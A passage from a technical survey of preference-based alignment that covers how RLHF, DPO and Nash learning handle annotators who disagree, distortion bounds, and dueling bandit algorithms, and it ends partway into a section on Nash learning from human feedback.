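Halpern and colleagues note one exception: with a linear link function, A's overall win rate depends only on the average reward gap. This holds only if no annotator's reward gap is so large that their choice becomes certain. The proof by Shirali and colleagues relies on preferences being as strong as the proof requires.

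### What a second label from the same person adds

Developers can learn more if they record which choices came from the same person. Suppose each person judges A against B twice, and the second judgment is independent of the first. In the population with the 70–30 split, people make the same choice both times in 71.4% of cases, because most of them lean clearly one way. If everyone favours A by 0.07, they do so in 50.1% of cases. Collecting two labels per person therefore distinguishes populations that look identical with one label each. If people remembered their first answer and repeated it, the disagreement between them would look larger than it is.

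Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to correct DPO. The correction approximates the overall win rate as:

win rate ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) · V

Here d is the average reward gap, V is the variance of that gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the link function, which measures how the function bends. Standard training in effect sets V to zero. Pairs of labels show how much choice probabilities vary across people, which gives an estimate of V.

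In a simulation with three groups who preferred different responses, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. But the approximation is accurate only for moderate disagreement. In the 70–30 example, the corrected formula fits the data whether A is ahead by 0.12, A is ahead by 1.9 or B is ahead by 2.0, so it does not determine which response is better. Two labels on one pair reveal that people disagree, but they may not be enough to recover the average reward.

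Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole distribution of rewards if each person's reward is a linear function of known features and some mild further conditions hold. Developers could then calculate the average reward or any other summary of the distribution.

There is also an exact method for finding the average reward gap between two responses if every type of person judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A versus everyone choosing B are the product of the individual odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the individual reward gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average.

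If seven people on a panel favour A by 1 and three favour B by 4, their preferences for A over B sum to 7 − 12 = −5, so a unanimous verdict is 148 times as likely to be for B as for A. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous, and the rest would go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of annotator, any loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, must ignore every case of disagreement if it is to find the right policy. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids the problem but requires more models.

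A test of the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, used three simulated annotator types, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulation kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the extra labels real annotators would have to supply.

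### How much average utility training can lose

A method that cannot find the best response may still find a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a trained policy falls short using distortion, which is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the trained policy's average utility. A distortion of 2 means the trained policy achieves half the highest possible average utility. They report the worst case over all populations, for a single prompt and unlimited comparisons.

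They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses by the same formula:

P(y beats y′) = σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′)))

The number η sets how reliably people choose the response they prefer. If a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

When each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½). This bound is the slope of the link function at zero divided by its average slope over the range of utilities. It is about 2.3 when η is 4.6, and close to η/2 when η is large.

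Suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. When η is 4.6, every response wins half its comparisons, so no method can find the special one except by luck. The special response has an average utility of 0.023, and each of the others has 0.0098. The ratio is 2.34, but choosing one of the others loses only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion can therefore be high even when the loss is small, if no response is worth much to the average person.

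Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other allowed policy, achieves the best possible guarantee. Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, can do much worse:

| Setting | RLHF and DPO, worst case for large η | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | Between about η and η²/4 | About η/2 |
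| KL limit, both responses drawn independently from one distribution | At least exponential in η | About η/2 |
| KL limit, responses drawn in correlated pairs | No upper limit | About η/2 |

The KL limit can keep the policy from producing the best response and force it to choose between responses whose rewards are badly estimated. Suppose 96% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 4% value only B, at 1. With η at 4.6, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, a KL limit can restrict the policy to A and B. RLHF then chooses B, with an average utility of 0.04, over A, with 0.21. Nash learning instead uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins 70% of the time.

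This example needs training data that differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. That can happen when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses, but the standard procedure samples both responses from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF with a KL limit can do under the standard procedure. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Haghtalab co-wrote, concentrates on the mismatch between the training data and the reference policy. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which are kept within fixed limits, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

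Gölz and colleagues show that the Nash guarantee also holds when the usual KL penalty replaces the KL limit. The guarantee is then relative to the best policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as the trained one. But Nash learning can still miss the response with the highest average utility. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the 70–30 example has η = 4 and average utilities of 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B. Without a KL limit, Nash learning always gives A, as RLHF does, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons. Its distortion is 1.71, below the guaranteed maximum of 2.07.

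### Using group membership and distributions of rewards

Much of this loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. If a chatbot were told which group each user belonged to, it could give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, and do better than any single policy.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Their method still needs only one comparison per person, but it requires each person's group memberships during training and use. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

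A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure utility. The method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

Another option is to keep the choices anonymous but have the reward model estimate a distribution of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's training data did not indicate which question each annotator had answered. In one version, the model estimated a mean and a variance for each response's reward. Differences between the means explained 53% of the estimated variation in reward in the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower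 percentage for the combined data revealed that it mixed two standards.

They then scored each response by a pessimistic estimate of its reward, near the bottom of its distribution. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Pessimistic scoring reduced this to 13.4% with a second version of the method, which estimates a probability for each of several reward levels. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without pessimistic scoring, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, so the improvement came from the pessimistic scoring.

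These distributions don't avoid the impossibility result. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the distributions. It is useful for flagging responses that need a closer look, but it does not measure how strongly people disagree.

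Response times, which *ResponseRank* uses as a sign of preference strength, may carry some of the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover the average preference of anonymous annotators from their choices and response times. The method assumes that people weigh evidence until it reaches a threshold, and that this threshold is the same for everyone.

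### Whether the average is the right target

The classic argument for averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. In the version presented in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities, which gives the same order as the average.

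Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons leave an unknown constant in each person's reward, so a rule that depends on these constants has no definite answer. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person is such a rule, because comparisons don't show who is worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid the problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. But this only shows which goals comparisons can support, so if fairness to the worst-off matters, the result is a reason to collect other data.

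Averaging people's utilities also requires a common unit, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves each person's unit arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry model sets the unit by how consistently each person answers. If two people care equally about a choice but one answers more carelessly, the careless person's fitted reward gaps are smaller and count for less in the average. Harsanyi's argument doesn't justify giving more weight to careful annotators.

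Some people object to adding utilities even when the units are comparable. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, also favours the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Strong preferences may also deserve less weight than averaging gives them. B has the higher average in the 70–30 example because a minority cares four times as much. Favouring B seems right if it tells low-income students about a grant, but wrong if it repeats a conspiracy theory that the minority is passionate about. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use the grant example to criticise Borda count, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count limits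 those people's influence, and some will see its tendency to favour broadly acceptable responses as an advantage. But it also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Two developers who knew everyone's utilities completely could therefore still disagree about which reward to train on.

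## What dueling bandit methods assume about rewards

Like all of these results, dueling bandit methods assume that people have rewards, although the data contain only their choices. Critics object that these methods need rewards nobody can observe. The objection succeeds if an algorithm must receive rewards to run. It is much weaker if rewards appear only in the proof that the algorithm works, or in the definition of regret used to measure its performance.

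### Learning from winners alone

An ordinary bandit algorithm, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, has to balance options that have given high rewards so far against others that might give higher ones. It needs a numerical reward for each choice.

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) introduced the dueling version of the bandit problem because search engines lack a numerical reward. Clicks are a poor substitute because users tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. But a search engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results get more clicks. Each round picks a winner without measuring how good either method is.

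The regret also depends on who would win. If w* is the best method and the learner picks w and w′, the regret for that round is:

regret = [P(w* beats w) − 1/2] + [P(w* beats w′) − 1/2]

Regret is zero when the learner picks the best method as both options in a duel, which in practice means showing only that method's results. Such a round gives the learner no information, because two identical options are equally likely to win.

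Yue and Joachims do assume a reward. In their model, each ranking method has a value, which "is never directly observed", and a link function turns differences in value into win rates. But their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, doesn't use these values. It changes the current method's parameters slightly in a random direction, compares the changed method with the current one, and moves in that direction if the changed method wins. The proof that average regret per round falls towards zero does use the values, and requires them to vary smoothly and have a single peak.

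In simulations, the algorithm did about as well as a rival that received exact win probabilities instead of single outcomes. Simulating users' choices required a hidden reward, and in one experiment Yue and Joachims used a standard measure of ranking quality as that reward. The algorithm doesn't need a reward to learn from people's choices, though experiments like this may suggest that it does.

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues study a finite list of options without assuming that the options have numerical values. They assume that the options have a true order and that a better option beats a worse one more than half the time. Two further conditions limit the margins by which win rates exceed 50%. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's margin over C must be at least the larger of the other two margins and at most their sum. For example, if A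 beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the margins are 10 and 20 points, so A must beat C between 70% and 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 77.8%, but these conditions allow any rate in that range.

One dueling bandit algorithm keeps an option as the champion and compares it with each remaining option in turn. It discards options that are clearly worse and replaces the champion when another option is clearly better. Its expected regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Other dueling bandit methods don't even assume that the options can be ranked from best to worst.

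### Utilities the learner never receives

The objection has most force against versions that define regret by a hidden reward. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, give each option a utility between 0 and 1. They score the learner by the average utility of the two options it picks, but the learner "does not observe this reward". It receives only the winner, which a linear link function determines:

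P(y beats x) = (1 + u(y) − u(x)) / 2

Suppose options A, B and C have utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner picks B and C to compare. Their average utility is 0.55, while picking A twice would have given 0.9, so the regret for the round is 0.35. The learner sees only which of the two wins, and C wins with probability (1 + 0.5 − 0.6)/2 = 0.45. If A's utility were 0.7, the regret would be 0.15, but C's chance of winning would still be 0.45.

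The learner therefore can't calculate its regret, but it doesn't have to. It needs to find out that A wins more often than the others, which it can do by comparing A with them.

With a linear link, regret in utility equals the regret that Yue and Joachims define with win rates. A would beat B 65% of the time and C 70% of the time. These rates exceed one half by 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.35. With enough comparisons, one could estimate this total without measuring utility.

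Under the Bradley-Terry model, regret measured in reward no longer equals regret measured in win rate. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define regret by a hidden reward and note that the two definitions agree up to constant factors if rewards are bounded. The factors can be large if the bounds are wide. When a response's reward is 1 below the best, the best response wins 73.1% of the time, which is 23.1 points above one half. When the gap is 10, it wins almost always, or about 50 points above one half, so the regret in reward is ten times as large but the regret in win rate is only slightly more than doubled. What a guarantee of low regret means therefore depends on whether large gaps should count in proportion to their size, which is a value judgment.

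Ailon and colleagues also consider scoring the learner by the utility of the option the user chooses, as an online shop might. When the learner picks B and C, the user gets 0.6 in 55% of cases and 0.5 in 45%, or 0.555 on average, so the regret is 0.345. They prove that if the better option is more likely to win, this regret is never higher in expectation than the average-utility regret, so an upper bound on expected average-utility regret applies to both.

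### Using wins in place of rewards

Ailon and colleagues show that an ordinary bandit algorithm can learn from duels if it receives wins instead of rewards. A standard algorithm of this kind is UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the option with the highest value of:

average reward so far + √(c · ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that makes the algorithm more likely to choose options it has tried less often. UCB requires a number after every choice, and we can score a duel as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But a win over a weak opponent means less than a win over a strong one, so two options' scores are comparable only if their opponents are equally strong on average.

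Their method, Doubler, keeps the opponents comparable by dividing the rounds into blocks:

1. Put one arbitrary option into a pool of opponents.
2. Reset the ordinary bandit algorithm and start a block of two rounds.
3. In each round, draw an opponent at random from the pool, let the bandit algorithm pick a challenger, and record who wins.
4. Give the bandit algorithm a reward of 1 if its challenger won and 0 if it lost.
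5. At the end of the block, replace the pool with all the challengers from that block, counting repeats. Return to step 2 with a block twice as long.

The pool doesn't change within a block. If its average utility is m, a challenger with utility u wins with probability (1 + u − m)/2, so challengers with higher utility win more often. With only B in the pool, A wins 65% of the time, B 50% and C 45%. Suppose the bandit algorithm picks A in half the rounds and B and C in a quarter each. The next pool then has an average utility of 0.725, and the win rates fall to 58.75%, 43.75% and 38.75%. A still leads B by 15 percentage points and C by 20, which is half the gaps in utility.

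Each block is therefore an ordinary bandit problem for the bandit algorithm, and the best option is the same in every block. The win rates change between blocks, so Doubler resets the algorithm to avoid mixing results against weak opponents with results against strong ones. The next pool of opponents improves as the challengers improve. The opponents' expected regret per round in one block equals the challengers' average regret in the previous block.

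The resets increase Doubler's regret bound. If the ordinary algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, Doubler's bound grows with the logarithm squared. If the ordinary regret grows like a power of the number of rounds, such as its square root, Doubler's bound is larger only by a constant factor. A second method, MultiSBM, avoids the extra logarithm when there are finitely many options. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible opponent, so each algorithm always faces the same opponent and never needs a reset.

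Sparring is a simpler method in which two ordinary bandit algorithms each pick one option, and the algorithm whose option wins receives 1 while the other receives 0. Ailon and colleagues tested it in 16 simulated scenarios with six options, running each scenario 400 times, and Sparring had the lowest regret in all of them. Some scenarios used link functions that their proofs did not cover, and one used win rates estimated from a working search engine.

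They couldn't prove a bound for Sparring, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing its behaviour. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, prove that the two algorithms' expected regrets add up to the dueling learner's regret, measured in win rates as Yue and Joachims do. If one algorithm picks B and the other picks C, their rewards total 1, because exactly one of them wins. If each had picked A against the other's actual choice, A would have won 65% of the time against B and 70% against C, for an expected total of 1.35. The difference is 0.35, the same regret as before.

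This equation holds for any set of win rates, whether or not they come from utilities. It leads to a useful guarantee if the two algorithms can handle rewards that change over time. Saha and Gaillard provide such algorithms and call the utility-based version "overly restrictive in practice".

A developer can also go in the other direction and run a dueling algorithm on observed rewards. Suppose each option gives a reward of either 0 or 1. The developer can simulate a duel by drawing one reward from each option, declaring the option with the higher reward the winner, and tossing a coin if they tie. If the first option gives 1 in 60% of cases and the second in 50%, the first wins 55% of these duels, exactly as the linear link requires. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses a simulation with two rewards per duel to prove that the ordinary regret is exactly twice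 the dueling regret. A very good dueling algorithm would therefore give a very good ordinary algorithm, so dueling bandits can't be much easier than ordinary ones. Because anyone who observes rewards can produce duels, a dueling algorithm also needs no more information than an ordinary one.

### Turning comparisons into reward labels

Wang, Liu and Jin place an interface between the annotators and a reinforcement learning algorithm that expects rewards. The algorithm asks for the reward of a response, and the interface returns an estimate, consulting the annotators only when it has to. It works as follows:

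1. Choose a class of candidate reward functions and generate one reference response with a random policy.
2. When the algorithm asks about a new response, calculate how much better or worse than the reference it is according to each remaining candidate.
3. If the candidates nearly agree, return one of their answers without consulting anyone.
4. If they disagree, collect m comparisons between the response and the reference. Use the inverse of the link function to convert the win rate into a reward gap, and return that gap.
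5. Discard the candidates that fit the collected gaps badly.

For example, if the response wins 69 of 100 comparisons and the link is logistic, the interface returns log(0.69/0.31), or 0.80. The reference response's reward remains unknown, but this doesn't matter because it shifts every label by the same amount.

The published interface uses a single reference. With a language model, this would mean comparing answers to different prompts with each other. A developer could instead keep one reference per prompt, but rewards would then again be known only up to a constant for each prompt.

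The reinforcement learning algorithm needs no more experience than it would with real rewards, provided that it tolerates small errors in them. The number of comparisons is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms:

d² / (α² · g²)

Here g is the label error that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward gaps. The eluder dimension d measures the complexity of the class of candidate rewards. It is roughly the number of times that candidates fitting all earlier responses can still disagree substantially about a new one. The interface therefore queries annotators about roughly d responses, each requiring about d/(α²g²) comparisons. Multiplying these two numbers gives the bound.

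The slope matters because step 4 converts win rates into gaps, which magnifies errors where the link is nearly flat. The slope of the logistic link is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. If gaps can reach 5 instead of 1, the factor 1/α² grows about 870-fold.

The number of responses generated during training doesn't appear in the bound. If annotators had to judge every response, their work would grow with the training run, and training would have to wait for them. Standard RLHF avoids the wait by fitting a reward model first. Wang, Liu and Jin argue that this approach requires good data from the start, because otherwise collecting examples of all the relevant behaviour can be as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself.

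They also describe a method that never produces reward labels. It keeps all the reward functions that make the observed choices sufficiently probable, and follows the policy that looks best under the most optimistic of them. It uses each comparison directly, so nobody has to judge the same pair m times. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d for the reward class, but also depends on how hard it is to learn how the environment responds to actions.

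In both methods, every reward is an estimate. Wang, Liu and Jin state that the reward "is assumed to be unobservable". The "reward" in the interface's name refers to what the interface outputs.

### What the guarantees require

These methods can run on any sequence of choices, but their guarantees depend on how people choose.

The first requirement is realisability: the true reward must belong to the class of functions the developers chose. Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, with hidden weights. If the features describe only tone and length but annotators also value accuracy, no choice of weights gives the true reward, and the guarantee no longer applies. A larger class makes realisability more plausible, but it also raises d and so the number of comparisons needed. For a short list of options with a separate utility for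 each, realisability requires only that utilities exist and that choices follow them.

The second requirement is a known link function, which matters more to some methods than to others. The interface by Wang, Liu and Jin uses the formula in step 4, so the wrong formula gives the wrong reward gaps and, as in Lemma 2, possibly the wrong policy. Doubler and Sparring never use the formula while running. If the true link is logistic, a better challenger in Doubler still wins more often against any fixed pool. Doubler's proof, however, needs the linear link because it relies on gaps in win rates staying the same from block to block. Ailon and colleagues extend MultiSBM's guarantee to a wider family of links, with extra regret that becomes negligible over many rounds.

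Third, the interface requires the link's slope to stay above some positive number α, a condition that Lemma 3 justifies. The logistic link satisfies this condition whenever the rewards stay within fixed limits, but α can be tiny.

Finally, most of the guarantees assume that each pair has a fixed win rate (stationarity) and that the outcome of a duel doesn't depend on earlier ones (independence). Busa-Fekete and colleagues state this as a standard assumption. An annotator who remembers a previous answer and repeats it violates independence. Suppose a developer collects 100 judgments of one pair from ten people, each of whom gives the same answer ten times. If the pair's win rate is about half, its standard error is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 independent judgments. An algorithm that assumes independence would use the 5-point figure, so its confidence intervals would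 be about a third of the correct width.

Asking 100 different people solves the problem of memory, but if they disagree, the interface's label represents their pooled choices. Those choices can favour the response with the lower average reward, as in the 70–30 example.

Some methods drop the assumption that preferences stay fixed (stationarity). *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) lets preferences vary over time and from one situation to the next, and lets the pair of options shown affect the next situation, as it might in a recommendation system. Saha and Gaillard let the win rates change in every round. They measure regret against the single option that would have done best over the whole period, which may be a poor standard if people's preferences have changed completely.

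Real users can violate any of these requirements, and developers can't always tell when they do. Developers also can't calculate regret in hidden reward, so they can't directly check whether a guarantee limiting that regret has held. The critics are right about this, but the problem is how strong the assumptions are, and developers can test some of them by observing choices more carefully.

### When large gaps make duels uninformative

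The factor 1/α² suggests that learning from comparisons could be impractically slow when some responses are much better than others. Two papers from September 2026 examine whether this slowdown is real. Both assume the Bradley-Terry model and a reward function from a general class.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, describe a link as saturated when the reward gap is so large that the outcome is almost certain. If the true gap is 8 and the learner's estimate is 6, the true win rate is 99.97% and the predicted one is 99.75%. The learner might not detect this error of 2 in the gap even after hundreds of duels.

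If rewards lie between −B and B, the largest possible gap between two rewards is 2B. The inverse of the logistic function's slope at that gap grows like e^(2B). It is 9.5 when B is 1 and about 22,000 when B is 5. Many earlier regret bounds multiply their main term by a factor like this.

A learner can avoid much of the problem by comparing good responses with other good responses. Each round of Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

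1. Find the reward function r₁ that best fits all the choices so far.
2. Pick the response a with the highest reward under r₁.
3. Collect all the reward functions that fit the choices nearly as well as r₁.
4. Choose an opponent b, and a function r from this collection, that maximise 2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

Apart from a constant, the expression in step 4 equals the estimated reward of b plus twice the amount by which r shrinks a's estimated lead over b. The algorithm therefore favors opponents that have high estimated rewards and might be even better. Suppose a has an estimated reward of 3, one opponent has 2.5 and another has −3, and the plausible functions can shrink a's lead over either opponent by at most 1. The first opponent scores 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 and the second scores −3 + 2 = −1. The algorithm picks the first, whose duel with a is much harder to predict and so more informative.

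Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why the regret of both responses matters, even if a developer plans to use only the first. When both have low regret, their rewards are close together, where the link function is steep. If only the first is good, the second may be so weak that the learner learns almost nothing from comparing them.

For rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, the regret after T rounds is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms:

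d√(BT) + d²B² / s²

Here s is the slope of the link at the largest possible gap, 2B. The exponential factor now appears only in the second term, which grows no faster than logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. As T increases, the first term eventually dominates, and it depends only mildly on B.

With d = 1, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes the second after about 8,000 rounds if B is 1, but only after about 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds if B is 5. Gaps of around 10 are not extreme for language models, since the rewards that Pukdee and colleagues fitted to real datasets had average gaps of about 9 to 11. The bound is an upper limit, so the algorithm may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical improvement at that scale. For the guarantee to hold, the algorithm must also search exactly over all responses and plausible reward functions in every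 round.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues also avoid an unfavourable dependence on the flattest part of the link function. They measure the complexity of the reward class in a way that accounts for how informative each comparison is under the logistic formula. Their regret bound implies that learning from preferences is "as statistically efficient as learning from direct reward observation", contrary to what earlier results suggested. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a learner that never observes a reward therefore needn't incur much more regret than one that does.

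### Bandits that observe both rewards and duels

In some bandit methods, the learner observes rewards as well as the outcomes of duels. In each round of *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the learner picks one option and receives its reward, and also picks a pair and observes which option wins. A recommendation system might work this way if users both rated films and chose between them.

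Wang, Zeng and colleagues assume only that the two kinds of feedback rank options in the same order, so an option with a higher average reward wins more than half its duels against one with a lower average. They don't assume a link function, so the learner can't infer the size of a reward gap from a win rate. The total regret weights the rewards lost by α and the regret from duels by 1 − α, where α is here a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets.

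To rule out a bad option, the learner can rely on whichever kind of feedback costs less. If the best opponent for each bad option is the best option overall, the lowest achievable regret for ruling it out is proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds multiplied by the smaller of:

α / (reward gap) and (1 − α) / (duel gap)

An option's reward gap is how far its average reward falls below the best option's, and its duel gap is how far the best option's win rate against it exceeds one half. With equal weights, ruling out an option with a reward gap of 0.1 and a duel gap of 0.3 incurs a loss of 5 units using rewards and 1.7 using duels. For an option with a reward gap of 0.3 and a duel gap of 0.05, the loss is 1.7 units using rewards and 10 using duels. A learner with both kinds of feedback can keep the loss to 1.7 units per option by using duels for the first and rewards for the second.

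Wang, Zeng and colleagues propose two algorithms. The simpler one keeps a single list of candidates and removes an option as soon as either kind of feedback shows that it is worse. The other estimates which kind of feedback adds less regret for each option and mostly uses that kind. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. If one kind of feedback doesn't count toward the regret, the learner can explore with it without adding to the total, which then stops growing with the number of rounds.

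These algorithms would fit the critics' description, since they can't run as designed without numerical rewards. But the rewards they observe may not be the true rewards. For example, a film rating can be a poor measure of how much someone enjoyed the film.

The versions compare as follows:

| Version | What it assumes about a reward | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bandit | Each option has an average reward | The reward of the chosen option |
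| Yue and Joachims | Hidden values and a link function | The winner |
| Yue, Broder and colleagues | A true order, with no numerical values | The winner |
| Ailon and colleagues | Hidden utilities and a link function | The winner |
| Wang, Liu and Jin's interface | A hidden reward in a known class, with a known link | Reward estimates inferred from winners |
| Li and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Ben Yahmed and colleagues | A hidden reward and the Bradley-Terry model | The winner |
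| Wang, Zeng and colleagues | Average rewards that agree in order with win rates | Both a reward and a winner |

Dueling bandit methods don't need access to rewards when the learner receives only the winner of each comparison. Many of these methods still assume that a reward exists, and their guarantees can fail if it doesn't. Standard RLHF has the same weakness, because its reward model also assumes a reward that nobody has observed.

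## Methods that assume no underlying reward

Some methods for learning from comparisons don't assume a reward. They start from a table of probabilities that each option beats each of the others. The table can contain any pattern of preferences, including cycles. A developer can estimate any entry directly by collecting more comparisons of that pair, but can't estimate a hidden reward directly. Without a reward to maximise, however, these methods need a new definition of "the best option".

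### What counts as the best option

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. Researchers have proposed four main goals for a learner that faces such a table:

| Goal | Definition | Does one always exist? | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | An option that beats every other option more than half the time | No | None |
| Copeland winner | An option that beats the most other options | Yes, but several can tie | A, B and C tie with one win each |
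| Borda winner | An option with the highest average win rate against the others | Yes, but several can tie | B and C tie at 55% |
| Von Neumann winner | A distribution over options that wins at least half the time on average against any option | Yes | A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2, C with 1/6 |

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the von Neumann winner as a goal for dueling bandits. When three options beat each other in a cycle, it picks each option with probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose B beats C 70% of the time, C beats A 80% and A beats B 60%. The margins above 50% are then 20, 30 and 10 points, so A, B and C get probabilities in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1. Against an opponent who always picks A, this mixture wins 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 40% + 1/6 × 80% = 50% of the time, and it also wins 50% against B and against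 C. Always choosing B would win only 40% of the time against A.

The proof that a von Neumann winner always exists uses the table to define a game between two players. Each player chooses a distribution over options, an option is drawn from each distribution, and the player whose option wins the comparison wins the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate one player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate the other can hold them to. The game is symmetric, so this rate is one half. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on that option.

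Duplicates can change the Copeland and Borda winners. Adding a second copy of A makes C the only Copeland winner, because C beats both copies. C also becomes the only Borda winner, since its average win rate rises to 63% while B's falls to 50%. The von Neumann winner still gives B half the probability and C a sixth, and the two copies of A share the remaining third. This stability is useful because language models often produce several nearly identical responses to a prompt.

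The definitions can disagree sharply. In a five-option example from Dudík and colleagues, one option is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, but the von Neumann winner gives it zero probability because another option beats it 75% of the time. Such conflicts were rare when the researchers sampled over a million tables from simulated users' choices between search rankings, and the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of them. It never included more than five options, and in the vast majority of cases it included only one or three.

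### Regret without utilities

Dudík and colleagues also define regret using only win rates. If the learner picks options a and b in each round, the total is:

regret = max over options k of Σ [(P(k beats a) − 1/2) + (P(k beats b) − 1/2)]

The sum runs over all rounds. Yue and Joachims's definition has the same form but compares the learner's picks with a single best option. The definition here compares them with whichever option would have done best against those picks, which always exists. In the example, a learner that always picks B for both sides of the duel has a regret of 0.2 per round, because A would have beaten B 60% of the time on each side. A learner that always picks C has a regret of 0.4 per round. If a learner draws both options from the von Neumann winner, its average regret per round approaches zero.

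Regret depends on the chosen goal. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms that measure regret by how many more options a Copeland winner beats than the learner's picks do. In the example, all three options are Copeland winners, so a learner could pick C forever with no Copeland regret, even though B beats C 70% of the time.

Dudík and colleagues' first algorithm extends Sparring to problems with context, such as a user's query, by treating whole policies as the options. Their bound on the regret grows like:

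√(K · T · log N)

K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and N the number of policies. Because regret depends on N only through a logarithm, adding policies increases it little, but the algorithm's running time and memory grow in proportion to N. This rules it out for language models, which have an astronomical number of possible policies. Two other algorithms avoid this growth in time and memory if a separate program can find the best policy for any given set of losses.

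Comparing whole policies can also create cycles that don't appear on any single prompt. Suppose three prompts are equally common, and annotators unanimously rank three models' answers A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. This is Condorcet's example with prompts in place of voters. A policy that gave the best of these answers to each prompt would beat all three models.

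### Nash learning from human feedback

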